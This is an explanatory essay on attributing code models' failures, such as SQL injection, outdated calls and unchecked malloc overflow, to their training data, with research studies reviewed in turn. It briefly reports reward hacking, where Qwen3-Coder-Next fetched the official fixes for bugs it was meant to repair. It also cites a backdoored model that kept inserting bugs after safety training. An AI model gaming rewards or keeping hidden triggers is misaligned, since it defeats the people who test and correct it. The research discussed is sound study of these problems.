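# Tracing the failures of code-writing AI models to their training data

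## What code models learn from, and how they fail

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete or repair software. Programmers use them to finish a line in an editor, draft a function from a description, or work through a bug report inside a coding agent, a program that lets the model run commands and edit files over many steps. Much of the code is usable, but some of it is wrong, insecure or years out of date. Training-data attribution is the attempt to find which training data are responsible for a given model behaviour, and to what extent. Ideally, it would trace a faulty line of code back to the files, examples or rewards behind it. How nearly this can be done depends on how the developers built the model and what records they kept.

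### The stages of training

Training begins with prediction. Developers collect a corpus (a large body of code and text), split it into tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of either, and adjust the model's parameters so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For a file of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the loss

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to T.

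This formula has no term for whether the program runs. If a call appears in thousands of files, the model learns to treat it as a likely continuation, whether or not the call is safe.

Most of the code comes from public repositories, the project folders programmers keep on sites such as GitHub. The Stack v2, the dataset behind the StarCoder2 models, is one of the better documented collections. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built it from the 6 September 2023 version of the Software Heritage archive, taking only the latest commit (saved revision) of each GitHub repository's main branch (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They had no project-level licence information for 96.93% of the repositories, so they ran a licence scanner over the files. They kept code with a permissive licence or none at all, and dropped copyleft and commercial code. They also filtered out auto-generated files, files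 with very long lines and files full of encoded data. These filters check surface features such as line length, so a short, tidy file with a security hole passes. Pull requests (proposed code changes and the discussion around them), notebooks and documentation brought the corpus to more than 900 billion unique tokens, and training made up to five passes over it.

The surviving record of this stage can be quite good. Lozhkov and colleagues published permanent identifiers for the source files they used. The successor dataset, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, lists each file's repository, commit, path, timestamp and detected licences, along with a number that groups the file with its near-duplicates. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3* lists the repositories, paths and commits for code used in its Nemotron 3 models. An investigator can use this list to fetch the files again if the repositories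 still exist.

Even these records have gaps. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, points out in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* that The Stack v3 holds one snapshot of each repository without its history, and that its automatic licence labels are error-prone. The training version also keeps only one file from each group of near-copies, the one from the repository with the most stars. A bug's provenance (the record of where the code came from, who wrote it and under what licence) may therefore lead to a popular project that copied the bug rather than to the person who introduced it. The crawl runs to August 2025, so it also contains a good deal of code that earlier models wrote or helped write.

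For many models, no such record is public. When Lozhkov and colleagues wrote, the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini offered access to their models without disclosing how they had made them. The developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder had released the parameters but not the training data. The parameters are a poor substitute for the data because, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains, a model does not store its data in any conventional form, and its parameters do not link back to their sources.

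Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of worked examples, typically a request paired with a good answer. The boundary between the two stages has blurred. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an intermediate stage that mixes GitHub code in 370 programming languages with pull requests, web pages and synthetic examples. A larger model rewrote the web pages into clean text, which raised the score on one coding benchmark from 54.38 to 63.09. The larger model also produced recordings of agents at work for the smaller model to imitate. The fine-tuning stage then used proprietary in-house data, agent recordings that had passed an execution check, and questions and answers based on documentation.

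All this helps the model but makes its behaviour harder to trace. A rewritten page no longer matches its original word for word, and a teacher model's answer has its own sources somewhere in the teacher's training data. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about unknown sources extending to a second layer. Outsiders usually have only a description of the kinds of data used at this stage, with some totals.

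In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program runs tests on the attempt, and training makes high-reward attempts more probable. The data are the tasks, the tests and the model's own attempts, and need not include an example answer to imitate. The Qwen Team synthesised about 800,000 tasks by putting bugs into existing codebases, keeping a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. For shorter exercises, they had models write the tests, then kept the tests on which independently generated solutions most agreed. This is a sensible filter, but a mistake shared by most of the solutions could get through it. Repository code can thus enter training a second time, as raw material for tasks. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports on 5,545 reinforcement-learning tasks made from existing codebases. A complete record of this stage would include every attempt and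 its score, but published accounts tend to give only the procedure and the number of tasks.

### Kinds of failure

"Failure" here covers generated code that is wrong, insecure, obsolete, inefficient or unlawfully copied, as well as other unwanted behaviour while coding. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of generated code and of training data, and sorts the failures into eight dimensions.

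| Dimension | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The code does not parse, gives wrong results, or calls functions that do not exist or no longer exist | 74 |
| Security | An attacker can exploit the code, or it protects data badly | 27 |
| Maintainability | Tangled structure makes later changes risky | 23 |
| Efficiency | The code wastes time or memory | 22 |
| Compliance | The code copies protected work, exposes personal data or is malicious by design | 14 |
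| Understandability | Names mislead, comments are missing, constants go unexplained | 13 |
| Robustness | Invalid input or an ordinary fault crashes the program | 11 |
| Generation derailment | The response is no usable answer: empty, cut off, repetitive or off the task | 11 |

A paper can count in several rows. The numbers measure how much researchers have studied each kind of failure, which may have little to do with how often it occurs. "Hallucination" has no row of its own. He et al. classify an invented function under correctness and an empty answer under derailment.

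A web program of about twenty lines that registers a new user illustrates how the dimensions of security, correctness and robustness overlap. One line inserts the visitor's input directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by their own commands can change what the database does. This security failure is called SQL injection. Another line fails on correctness because it calls `append()` on a table from the data-handling library pandas, which removed that method in version 2.0. The program also fails on robustness because its database calls have no exception handling, so a locked database or a missing table makes the request fail.

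The defects also interact. The `append()` line comes before the line that executes the database command, so with a current version of pandas the request crashes before any injection can happen. A developer who fixes only the crash makes the injection possible. The unsafe command and the outdated method may well have different sources in the training data, so anyone tracing the program's failure to that data has to decide first which defect to trace.

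A second illustration in the review pairs a snippet of training code that fetches the weather for a city with a snippet of generated code that fetches a share price. Both import `urllib2`, a module that existed in Python 2 but is gone from Python 3. He and colleagues present the pair as an illustration, not as a recovered case, and no standard version of Python could run either snippet, because both also use a way of formatting text that was introduced in Python 3.6. The pattern is still realistic enough. Genuine Python 2 code was correct when it was written and became a source of failures only because the language changed, so inspecting a file in isolation will not always reveal that it is bad training data.

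### Causes outside the training data

Such a pair does not by itself show that the old code caused the new failure. He et al. collect twelve families of reported links between flawed data and flawed output, but insist that these links be interpreted alongside the model's architecture, its optimisation and alignment, the prompt and retrieved context, decoding, and the tools around the model.

The prompt is probably the easiest of these to overlook. If the file open in the editor already imports the outdated `urllib2`, a model trained to continue text is likely to keep using it. Retrieved context, meaning documentation or project files that a tool looks up and adds to the prompt, can have the same effect if it includes an outdated manual page. Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the safe form of a database command a probability of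 90% and the unsafe form 10%. If the system samples in proportion to those probabilities, it will produce the unsafe form about one time in ten, so a second run may not reproduce the failure.

Capacity matters because a small model may fail to learn a rule even when its corpus contains many examples of it. Optimisation also matters, because training on the same corpus with different settings, or with a different procedure for aligning the model with human preferences, produces different parameters and different mistakes.

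Whether a code model succeeds can depend on the format in which the surrounding tools expect commands. The Qwen Team measured how well models keep to the formats of five coding environments. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 100% in one environment and 0% in another, although only the format had changed. The Qwen Team connects weaknesses of this sort with training on a single format, and found that its own model did better on a standard bug-fixing benchmark when the same volume of training data included more formats. A failure immediately caused by a format mismatch can therefore stem from a gap in the training data.

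### What attribution can mean

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of data attribution as understanding which training data most influenced a model's output, and calls this a fundamental open problem. Code authorship attribution is a separate field with a similar name, which uses a program's style to identify who wrote it. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained models to pick the author of a snippet from a known set, using about 12,000 snippets by 463 developers. A correct answer identifies the programmer but doesn't show whether any code model learned from that programmer's work.

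The other related area of research attributes a model's output to its prompt. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures how far an answer depended on a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer, and uses the measurements to train models to name what they relied on. An investigator can test the influence of material in a prompt by removing it and running the model again, because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Testing the influence of training data in the same way requires, in principle, retraining the model without it.

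Within training-data attribution proper, people ask at least four different things.

The simplest question is one of exposure, meaning whether a given piece of code was in the corpus at all. Anyone can look this up in an open corpus, and Hugging Face offers developers a search tool for doing so. If the corpus is closed, an outsider has to use a membership test, which estimates the answer from the model's behaviour. Exposure alone does not show that the code had any effect.

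Another method is a resemblance search, which ranks training code by its similarity to the generated code. For the share-price program, it would rank the weather snippet near the top. It would presumably also return many other old scripts, with no way to tell which of them influenced the program.

Influence is a causal notion. It concerns what would change if a training example were added, removed or given a different weight. For an example z in a corpus D, one can write the effect of including it as

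influence of z = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without z),

where f is the attribution target, the measured quantity whose cause is in question, such as the log-probability of the buggy line. A positive value means that z made the bug more likely. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a direct check on natural-language facts. Its training data contain planted falsehoods, with "Italy" changed to "Canada", so that a model places the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada. The researchers removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each such entity and trained again. False answers became rarer when attribution methods chose the examples than when simpler baselines did.

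Finally, a failure may come from a whole class of data or from a reward. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Coder-Next learned to use version-control commands to fetch the official fix for a bug it was supposed to repair. A single training file probably doesn't explain this behavior, because a copied fix earned the same reward as an original one if it passed the tests.

These questions can have different answers for the same failure. In the `urllib2` case, the old call is surely in any large crawl of public code, and a search would find many similar examples. But deleting one weather script would hardly change the model if thousands of similar files remained, while deleting all the Python 2 code might. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim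 about the data and leave out the negative results from the others.

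## Why debugging calls for tracing failures to data

Fixing an ordinary bug usually takes four steps. The programmer reproduces the failure with an input that triggers it, locates the responsible lines, changes them, and reruns the test suite to check for regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. Locating the responsible lines may take days, but they exist somewhere in the source code because the program does what that code specifies.

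A code model's source code only describes how to combine the model's parameters, and it would be the same if the model never made a given mistake. An unsafe database command, for example, results from billions of parameters that training adjusted together. Developers can still reproduce the failure with the same prompt and decoding settings, and they can run tests after a change, but they have no line of code to correct. The training data are the nearest substitute, because people can read them, edit them and train on them again.

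### From hospital records to code

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) proposed that machine-learning developers use influence functions, a technique from statistics, for debugging, among other purposes. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

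Koh and Liang's clearest debugging case uses the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, and Koh and Liang deliberately introduced a fault by deleting the records of 20 who had not returned. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the resulting model misjudged many children in the test data. Inspecting the parameters did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 patient features had a larger weight than the one marking children. Koh and Liang picked a misjudged child at random and computed the influence of every training record on that prediction. The records of the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

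In another experiment, they flipped the labels on a tenth of a spam filter's 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking the emails one by one. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data sooner than checking in random order or starting with the emails the model fitted worst.

Both faults were favourable cases for the method because the models were small, the researchers knew what they had broken, and only four records were relevant to the error in the hospital case. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital. They hoped that examining models through their training data would become "a standard part of the toolkit". *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports that researchers have used the technique to debug models and find mislabelled data,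 but that others found its estimates for neural networks can differ from the results of actual retraining.

*Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding debugging similar to Koh and Liang's (2017) to audits of code models. Its framework, DataTrust, pairs each kind of failure with a suspected kind of bad data, such as insecure output with insecure training code, or outdated output with outdated code. "Root cause attribution" starts when an audit finds a vulnerability in generated code, such as a recently disclosed one. The system then uses influence functions, similarity search and other methods to find functions in the training data that may have contributed. An agent built on a language model compares these candidates with the known pattern of the vulnerability and decides which to keep. From these, the system extracts what the bad examples have in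 common and turns it into an inspection rule, such as a query for CodeQL, a tool that searches code for dangerous patterns. Running the rule over the corpus should find more examples that earlier inspections missed, which the developer can filter out before training again.

Moving from single examples to a rule makes sense, because a rule can gather thousands of similar files that no list of top suspects would contain. But the agent's comparison establishes only resemblance, and only the later retraining could show influence. DataTrust is also a proposal, with no results. Wang and colleagues planned to start with a prototype covering a few concerns, such as security and copyright, on open models such as StarCoder, and they acknowledged that methods like influence functions had not been tested on code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) later addressed the narrower task of tracing a malicious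 completion to fine-tuning examples that an attacker had planted.

Any plan of this sort relies on an argument that its proponents tend to leave implicit. One can set it out as follows.

1. Training data cause some of the failures of code models.
2. An investigator can find the responsible data at an acceptable cost.
3. Changing those data removes the failure without causing others.
4. The alternatives (filtering outputs, prompting, static analysis and further fine-tuning) leave the cause in place.

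If all four hold for a given failure, the model's developers have good reason to trace it to the data. They hold to very different degrees, and for some failures at least one is false.

### Inferring a cause from shared mistakes

There is little doubt that training data cause failures in general. He and colleagues describe a pre-training experiment in which researchers removed code that failed to compile and kept the architecture, amount of training, settings and the rest of the data the same. Removing that code led to more correct output. He and colleagues note that few studies isolate one property of the data in this way. For most individual failures, researchers infer the cause from how the output looks.

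In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models the same 500 security-sensitive programming requests and ran the 3,500 resulting programs through an analyser called COBALT. It found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, with rates from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. For 1,055 findings, a mathematical solver also produced an input that would trigger the fault. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the analyser, which gives them a commercial interest in the result. They did not test the developers' most capable models, leaving those for later work.

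One mistake appeared in the output of all seven models. A C program that needs room for n integers has to request it in bytes, and the models typically wrote `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. Suppose an integer takes 4 bytes and the machine does the multiplication in 32 bits. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to 4. The program receives room for a single integer and then writes more than a billion of them, overwriting whatever lies beyond. A safe version checks the size of n first, and none of the seven models wrote the check consistently. (On a 64-bit machine the product normally fits, so the solver's proof depends on the 32-bit assumption.)

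Blain and Noiseux think this consistency points to the training data. They write that the vast majority of C code on the internet lacks the check, and that the models appear to have learned the unchecked version as correct. As evidence, they cite a smaller experiment with 50 requests and five models, in which explicitly telling the models to guard against overflow made essentially no difference to the memory-allocation failures.

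This explanation is plausible, but Blain and Noiseux neither counted the checks in any corpus nor trained a model to test it. The experiment with instructions suggests that the habit lies in the parameters rather than in a careless prompt. It does not show whether the models learned the habit from the original corpus, from later fine-tuning or from reinforcement learning, where a program with the unchecked line would pass any test that uses a reasonable n. When Blain and Noiseux returned 89 of the flawed programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models identified 70 as vulnerable, so they had also learned somewhere in training that such code is unsafe. Blain and Noiseux suggest that training for security review fails to carry over to writing code, which is a different explanation from bad C code on the internet.

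*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same inference from a larger sample, about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. The larger sample makes this pattern more certain but doesn't clarify its cause, because the models share much besides their data, including the training objective and the way developers test them.

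Sometimes a failure does not come from the training data that seems its most likely source. He et al. recount that Codex, an early code model, produced biased comments resembling those of GPT-3, but researchers who inspected the comments in the GitHub code used to fine-tune it did not find the same associations.

A proper test of the memory-allocation hypothesis would use a corpus that the researchers control. They would count the allocations with and without a check, then train one model on the original corpus and an otherwise identical model on a version with checks added. A third model, trained after removing a similar amount of unrelated C code, would show whether any change to the corpus has the same effect. Because training depends partly on chance, they would need to train several models on each version. They would then give all the models the same requests repeatedly and compare how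 often they omit the check. If omissions became rarer only in the models trained on the corrected code, the data would be a cause. If the rate of omissions didn't change, the researchers would have to look for another explanation.

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a small experiment with roughly this design. They took 113,811 Python functions, removed the 6,965 that the security scanner Bandit had flagged, and trained one copy of the model CodeT5 on the full set and a second copy on the remainder. They gave both copies five requests. Most of the output was too broken to judge. When asked to look up a user in a database, the copy trained on the full set pasted the username into the command, which permits SQL injection, while the copy trained on the filtered set used placeholders, which are safe. The second copy's command also repeated one condition over and over and needed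 repair.

Xia and Alalfi rightly call their evidence weak, since it rests on one difference on one request. CodeT5 had also been trained on other code before the experiment, so the filter affected only the last part of its training. Still, they changed the data and observed the result, which isn't possible in a survey of finished models.

### Cost and redundancy

If a failure does come from the data, the direct way to measure each example's influence is to retrain the model without it. That takes one training run per example, which *Under the Influence* (2026) rules out for large language models. The method is laborious even on a small scale. To check the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained once on the full set and once without each of the 50 examples.

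The repetition was necessary because two training runs on identical data already differ, and adding or removing one example rarely matters as much as that difference. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates the problem with a small network trained on measurements of concrete. In comparisons of individual runs, the predicted and actual effects of removing an example were almost uncorrelated. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed slight but real differences between the examples.

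Redundancy is a more basic problem. As with the old weather script, removing one of many similar files barely changes the model, so a test that removes one file at a time would miss their combined effect. Adding up estimated scores overstates that effect instead. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the case of two near-duplicates that each look highly influential alone. The sum of their scores is too high because adding both files has about the same effect as adding one.

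Repeated material is also what a model tends to learn best. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives examples from a model fine-tuned on questions and answers, with each generated answer scored from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the reference answer. A record with near-duplicates in the training data scored 0.499, a record that appeared once scored 0.086, and a record the model had never seen scored 0.062. The habits that a code model has learned most firmly are therefore probably among the hardest to trace to any single file.

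Estimation methods avoid the retraining but still work poorly when many documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible for each answer. They then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. A method called TRAK recovered about 90% when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%.

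Part of this problem can be fixed. Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in each document carry the relevant fact, while standard methods average over the whole document. By scoring only the strongest tokens and changing the loss used to compute the scores, they raised the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, also did well throughout because the invented names were so distinctive. It would lose that advantage with the unchecked `malloc`, because a keyword search would return practically every C file that allocates memory.

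The size of real corpora adds to the computation required. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that an influence calculation has to compare each output under investigation with every training example. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Coder's corpus has 603 million files and suggest inspecting a sample first. This is reasonable for a common pattern, but if only three files document an obscure library incorrectly, a sample could easily miss them.

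Whether the compute required is acceptable depends on how many examples contributed to the failure. If a mistake comes from a handful of files, a ranked list of likely sources may be enough. If a habit is as widespread as the unchecked allocation, no single file is meaningfully responsible, and the developer does better to suspect the whole class of files and find it with a search rule. Testing each such hypothesis takes a few training runs, which is still a lot of compute for a large model but far less than a run per file.

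### What else the fix changes

After finding the responsible data, developers still have to decide what to do with them. The four children in the hospital experiment were real patients with accurate records. Deleting their records would have left the model with no children to learn from, when the fault was that the other 20 were missing. An attribution method scores only the examples that are present, so it can identify good data that have too much influence because other data are missing.

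Code that teaches a bad habit usually teaches other things as well. A C file with an unchecked allocation may be an excellent implementation of a compression algorithm. If most C files lack the check, removing them all would leave the model with much less C to learn from. Adding the checks automatically would preserve the rest of what the files teach, but someone has to verify that the rewriting introduces no new mistakes.

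He and colleagues report mixed results from several attempts at cleaning training data. In the most encouraging one, a manually curated set of security fixes produced a model that was both safer and more often correct than one trained on an uncurated set about 19 times as large. Removing long files from a corpus, by contrast, improved results on short programming exercises only when computing power was limited, and the improvement vanished with more training. It also made the model worse at handling long files, which a developer who checked only the short exercises would have missed.

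Cleaning the training data may also leave most of the failures in place. When researchers removed syntactically invalid code from a training set, the share of invalid programs that the model generated fell from 7.13% to 6.68%. The improvement was statistically detectable, but most of the invalid output evidently had other causes or came from data that the cleaning had not touched. In another project, several changes to the training data, made together, improved every model tested. Two of those changes, applied separately, had inconsistent effects that were not statistically significant, so the developers did not know which part of the fix was responsible for the improvement.

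In ordinary software, a programmer who changes one function leaves the text of all the others unchanged, which narrows down where to look for regressions. But retraining a model after deleting some of its training files can change every parameter, so the tests afterwards have to cover everything the model was good at, including abilities with no apparent connection to the deleted files.

### The case for repairing the output

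Among the alternatives to tracing, prompts and scanners leave the cause of a failure in place almost by definition, since neither changes the model. This matters only if leaving it there does harm.

Prompting is the simplest alternative, but results vary. In the 50-request experiment by Blain and Noiseux, security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, or by two programs per model. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which a short security instruction reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%. The two findings may be compatible, because 56% is the best case, and Blain and Noiseux also saw modest gains in authentication and cryptography. Instructions probably help much with only some mistakes.

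Further fine-tuning does change the parameters, so it could in principle remove the habit without anyone finding its source. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, expects insecure patterns absorbed in pre-training to be hard to overcome. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* mentions an experiment in which a model trained to insert bugs under a certain condition kept doing so after safety training. But the researchers had instilled that behaviour on purpose, and an ordinary bad habit might be easier to train away.

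The best argument against tracing is that machines can check code, which they can't do for most other text. A compiler rejects an invalid program within seconds. Tests catch many wrong results, and scanners find many known vulnerabilities. None of these checks requires access to the training data, so they work just as well on code from a closed model. They also catch the same flaw whether it came from an old tutorial, a misleading prompt or an unlucky choice in decoding. If importing `urllib2` fails, the coding agent can read the error message and replace the import without anyone having to find the Python 2 script behind the mistake or retrain the model.

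Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, tested this kind of repair for security. They ran CodeQL on generated programs and asked the models to fix the vulnerabilities it found. Vulnerability rates fell for every model. GPT-4o's fell by 7.3%, 15.7% and 8.7% on three benchmarks, and more detailed explanations of the problem brought further gains on two of the three. Asking the models to anticipate their own vulnerabilities before writing code helped less, improving results by an average of 1.9%. Telling a model what is wrong with a specific program seems to work better than a general warning, and it doesn't require knowing where the mistake came from.

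Output checks can catch only what they test for. As He and colleagues note, vulnerable code can compile and run correctly, so it may pass every functional test. In the experiments by Blain and Noiseux, six established scanning tools together missed 88 of 90 flaws that the solver had confirmed, and CodeQL found none of them. The comparison favours Blain and Noiseux's own product, since their analyser defined the flaws that the others had to find. Even so, a repair loop built on CodeQL would have missed these flaws, and so would a filter that used the same queries to clean the training data. The tool that did find them was also a check on outputs, and it needed no knowledge of the models' training.

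Checks also catch flaws only if someone runs them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Users who believe their code is secure are unlikely to run an extra scan. Correcting the training data, if it works, helps these users too, and it saves everyone else from repeatedly fixing the same mistake. Repairing a program also doesn't show where its code came from, including whether the model copied it from protected code.

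These benefits would rarely justify searching the corpus for the source of an invalid import that the agent replaces a second later. The unchecked allocation is a stronger candidate because it recurs across requests, persists despite an explicit instruction and gets past common scanners. But the habit is so widespread that the search would have to look for a class of code, and would be unlikely to identify the particular files the model learned it from.

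## Whether the model had seen the bug in training

Testing for exposure means checking whether a given piece of code appears in the training data, which requires deciding what counts as the same code. Whole files are often too long to recur exactly, while a short call such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` is so common that finding it proves little. Researchers therefore tend to search for exact strings of tens of characters.

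### Looking code up in an open corpus

A plain text search of an open corpus has to read the whole corpus for every query. A search index is faster but can take more space than the corpus. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposed a record that shows only whether a string was in the corpus and takes up about 3% of the space of the original data.

The record is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, a program runs it through hash functions, which turn the string into positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a string, the program computes its positions the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is still 0, the string was never stored, so the filter gives no false negatives. If they are all 1, the string was probably stored, but the match may be a false positive, because other strings can set the same bits.

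To save space, Marone and Van Durme cut each document into consecutive blocks of 50 characters and stored only those. A query looks up every 50-character string in the snippet, including overlapping ones. They chose 50 because strings of that length rarely recur. In a large sample of text, about 1.6% of 50-character strings also occurred elsewhere, compared with 79% of 10-character strings.

This saving creates a minimum length for queries. Suppose the blocks are four characters long and a document consists of `abcd`, `efgh` and `ijkl`. The string `cdef` is in the document but matches no block. The longer string `cdefghi` contains `efgh`, so it produces a match. In general, if blocks of width w start every s characters, a snippet needs s + w − 1 characters to be sure of containing a whole block. A snippet of that length has s positions where a string of width w could start and still fit,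 and one of any s consecutive positions is the start of a block. With blocks of 50 characters every 50 characters, the minimum is 50 + 50 − 1 = 99.

Marone and Van Durme set the false-positive rate at one in a thousand per window. This hardly matters for a long document, because a genuine match produces a chain of neighbouring blocks, while chance matches are isolated. It matters more for a 99-character snippet, which has 50 windows. The probability that at least one matches by chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

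The developers of the first StarCoder model built such a filter for their training data. *StarCoder* (2023) describes it as a quick first check on generated code, which users can follow up in a full search index. The filter does not exclude generic snippets, so a match may only mean that many people write the same code.

### Bug-fix pairs in The Stack v2

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used a filter of this kind to test whether code models repeat bugs from their training data. They took 16,899 pairs from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of "simple, stupid bugs" from open-source Java projects. Each pair contains a faulty statement and the version that replaced it. They looked up both versions in The Stack v2.

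| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Mean number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues had to pad shorter statements to 99 characters (not counting spaces and line breaks) with surrounding code on both sides. Every window then includes the middle of the statement but can miss one end. If the bug and the fix differ only at that end, a single matching block can make it look as if the model saw both in training.

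Chance matches are a bigger concern. A query of minimum length needs only one matching block to count as seen, so about 5% of the unseen versions could be counted as seen by chance. With more than 11,000 unseen pairs, that could put several hundred in the bug-only group and a similar number in the fix-only group. But these errors are unrelated to how a model behaves, so they would be more likely to make a real difference between the groups look smaller than to create a false one.

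Al-Kaswan and colleagues had few models to choose from, because only two of the 50 best performers on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. They tested the three sizes of StarCoder2, along with Mellum-4B, from the software company JetBrains, and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face. All had trained on code from The Stack v2. Mellum had also trained on undisclosed data, which may have included some of the bugs counted as unseen.

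In the first part of the experiment, they gave each model the code preceding the statement and recorded the probability it assigned to every token of the buggy and fixed versions. There is no standard way to turn these probabilities into one score, so they tried several. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each score favoured the fix for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model.

| Score | Only fix seen | Neither seen | Both seen | Only bug seen |
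|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 62 | 57 | 51 | 44 |
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 54 | 49 | 38 |
| Gini coefficient (how unequal they are) | 60 | 54 | 48 | 40 |
| Highest probability | 58 | 63 | 65 | 70 |
| Lowest probability | 68 | 76 | 73 | 78 |
| Length (always picks the longer version) | 59 | 54 | 53 | 48 |

The two means and the Gini coefficient favoured whichever version the model had seen, while the highest and lowest probabilities favoured the fix in every group. SmolLM3 and Mellum showed much the same contrast, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that Mellum still favoured the fix on perplexity when it had seen only the bug. That result conflicts with Mellum's geometric mean, which favoured the bug. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, so the two scores should always favour the same version, and one of the two figures is presumably a mistake.

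The effect of exposure also depended on the kind of bug. When the fix changed an operator, for example from `<` to `<=`, all the models favoured the fix regardless of exposure. Exposure mattered much more when the bug was a wrong number. For these bugs, Mellum's geometric mean favoured the fix by 87 pairs to 31 when only the fix was in the corpus, and the bug by 102 to 56 when only the bug was. One possible reason is that the surrounding code often indicates which operator is needed but seldom whether a limit should be 30 or 60, so the model has to rely more on memory for numbers. A few kinds of bug were favoured even when they were absent from the corpus. For example, when the fix changed a unary operator, such as the `!` that negates a condition, Mellum favoured the bug in 18 of 23 pairs although only the fix had been in the corpus.

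In the second part, the models wrote the code themselves. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave them the preceding code, sampled five completions for each pair and checked for exact matches with the buggy or fixed version. In every exposure group, the models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix. They did so most often when only the bug had been in the corpus and least often when neither version had. Seeing only the fix in training made StarCoder2 slightly more likely to write it and made little or no difference to SmolLM3. The three sizes of StarCoder2 behaved similarly.

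### Why the scores and the completions disagree

The lowest token probability favours the fix, even though the same models mostly write the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a model "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation is that the lowest token probability does not measure how likely the model is to write the whole line.

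That likelihood is the product of all the token probabilities. Suppose the four tokens of a bug have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the four tokens of its fix have 0.3 each. The lowest probability is 0.1 for the bug and 0.3 for the fix, so the fix gets the higher score. But the product is 0.0486 for the bug and 0.0081 for the fix, so a model sampling from these probabilities would write the bug six times as often as the fix.

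Length adds to the discrepancy. The fixes tended to be longer than the bugs, and each extra token multiplies a line's probability by a number no greater than 1. Unlike sampling, the geometric mean corrects for length. The sampling settings also made likely tokens somewhat more likely and excluded the least likely ones.

The results for StarCoder2-7B give another reason to doubt that the lowest probability shows what a model has learned about correct code. This measure favoured the fix in 78% of pairs when the model had seen only the bug, but in 68% when it had seen only the fix, even though seeing the fix should have raised the figure.

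### How old bugs stay in the corpus

The Stack v2 keeps only the latest commit of each repository, but it can still contain bugs that programmers fixed long ago. Programmers copy files from one project to another, and a fix to the original doesn't reach the copies. If nobody maintains the project with the copy, its latest version still contains the bug.

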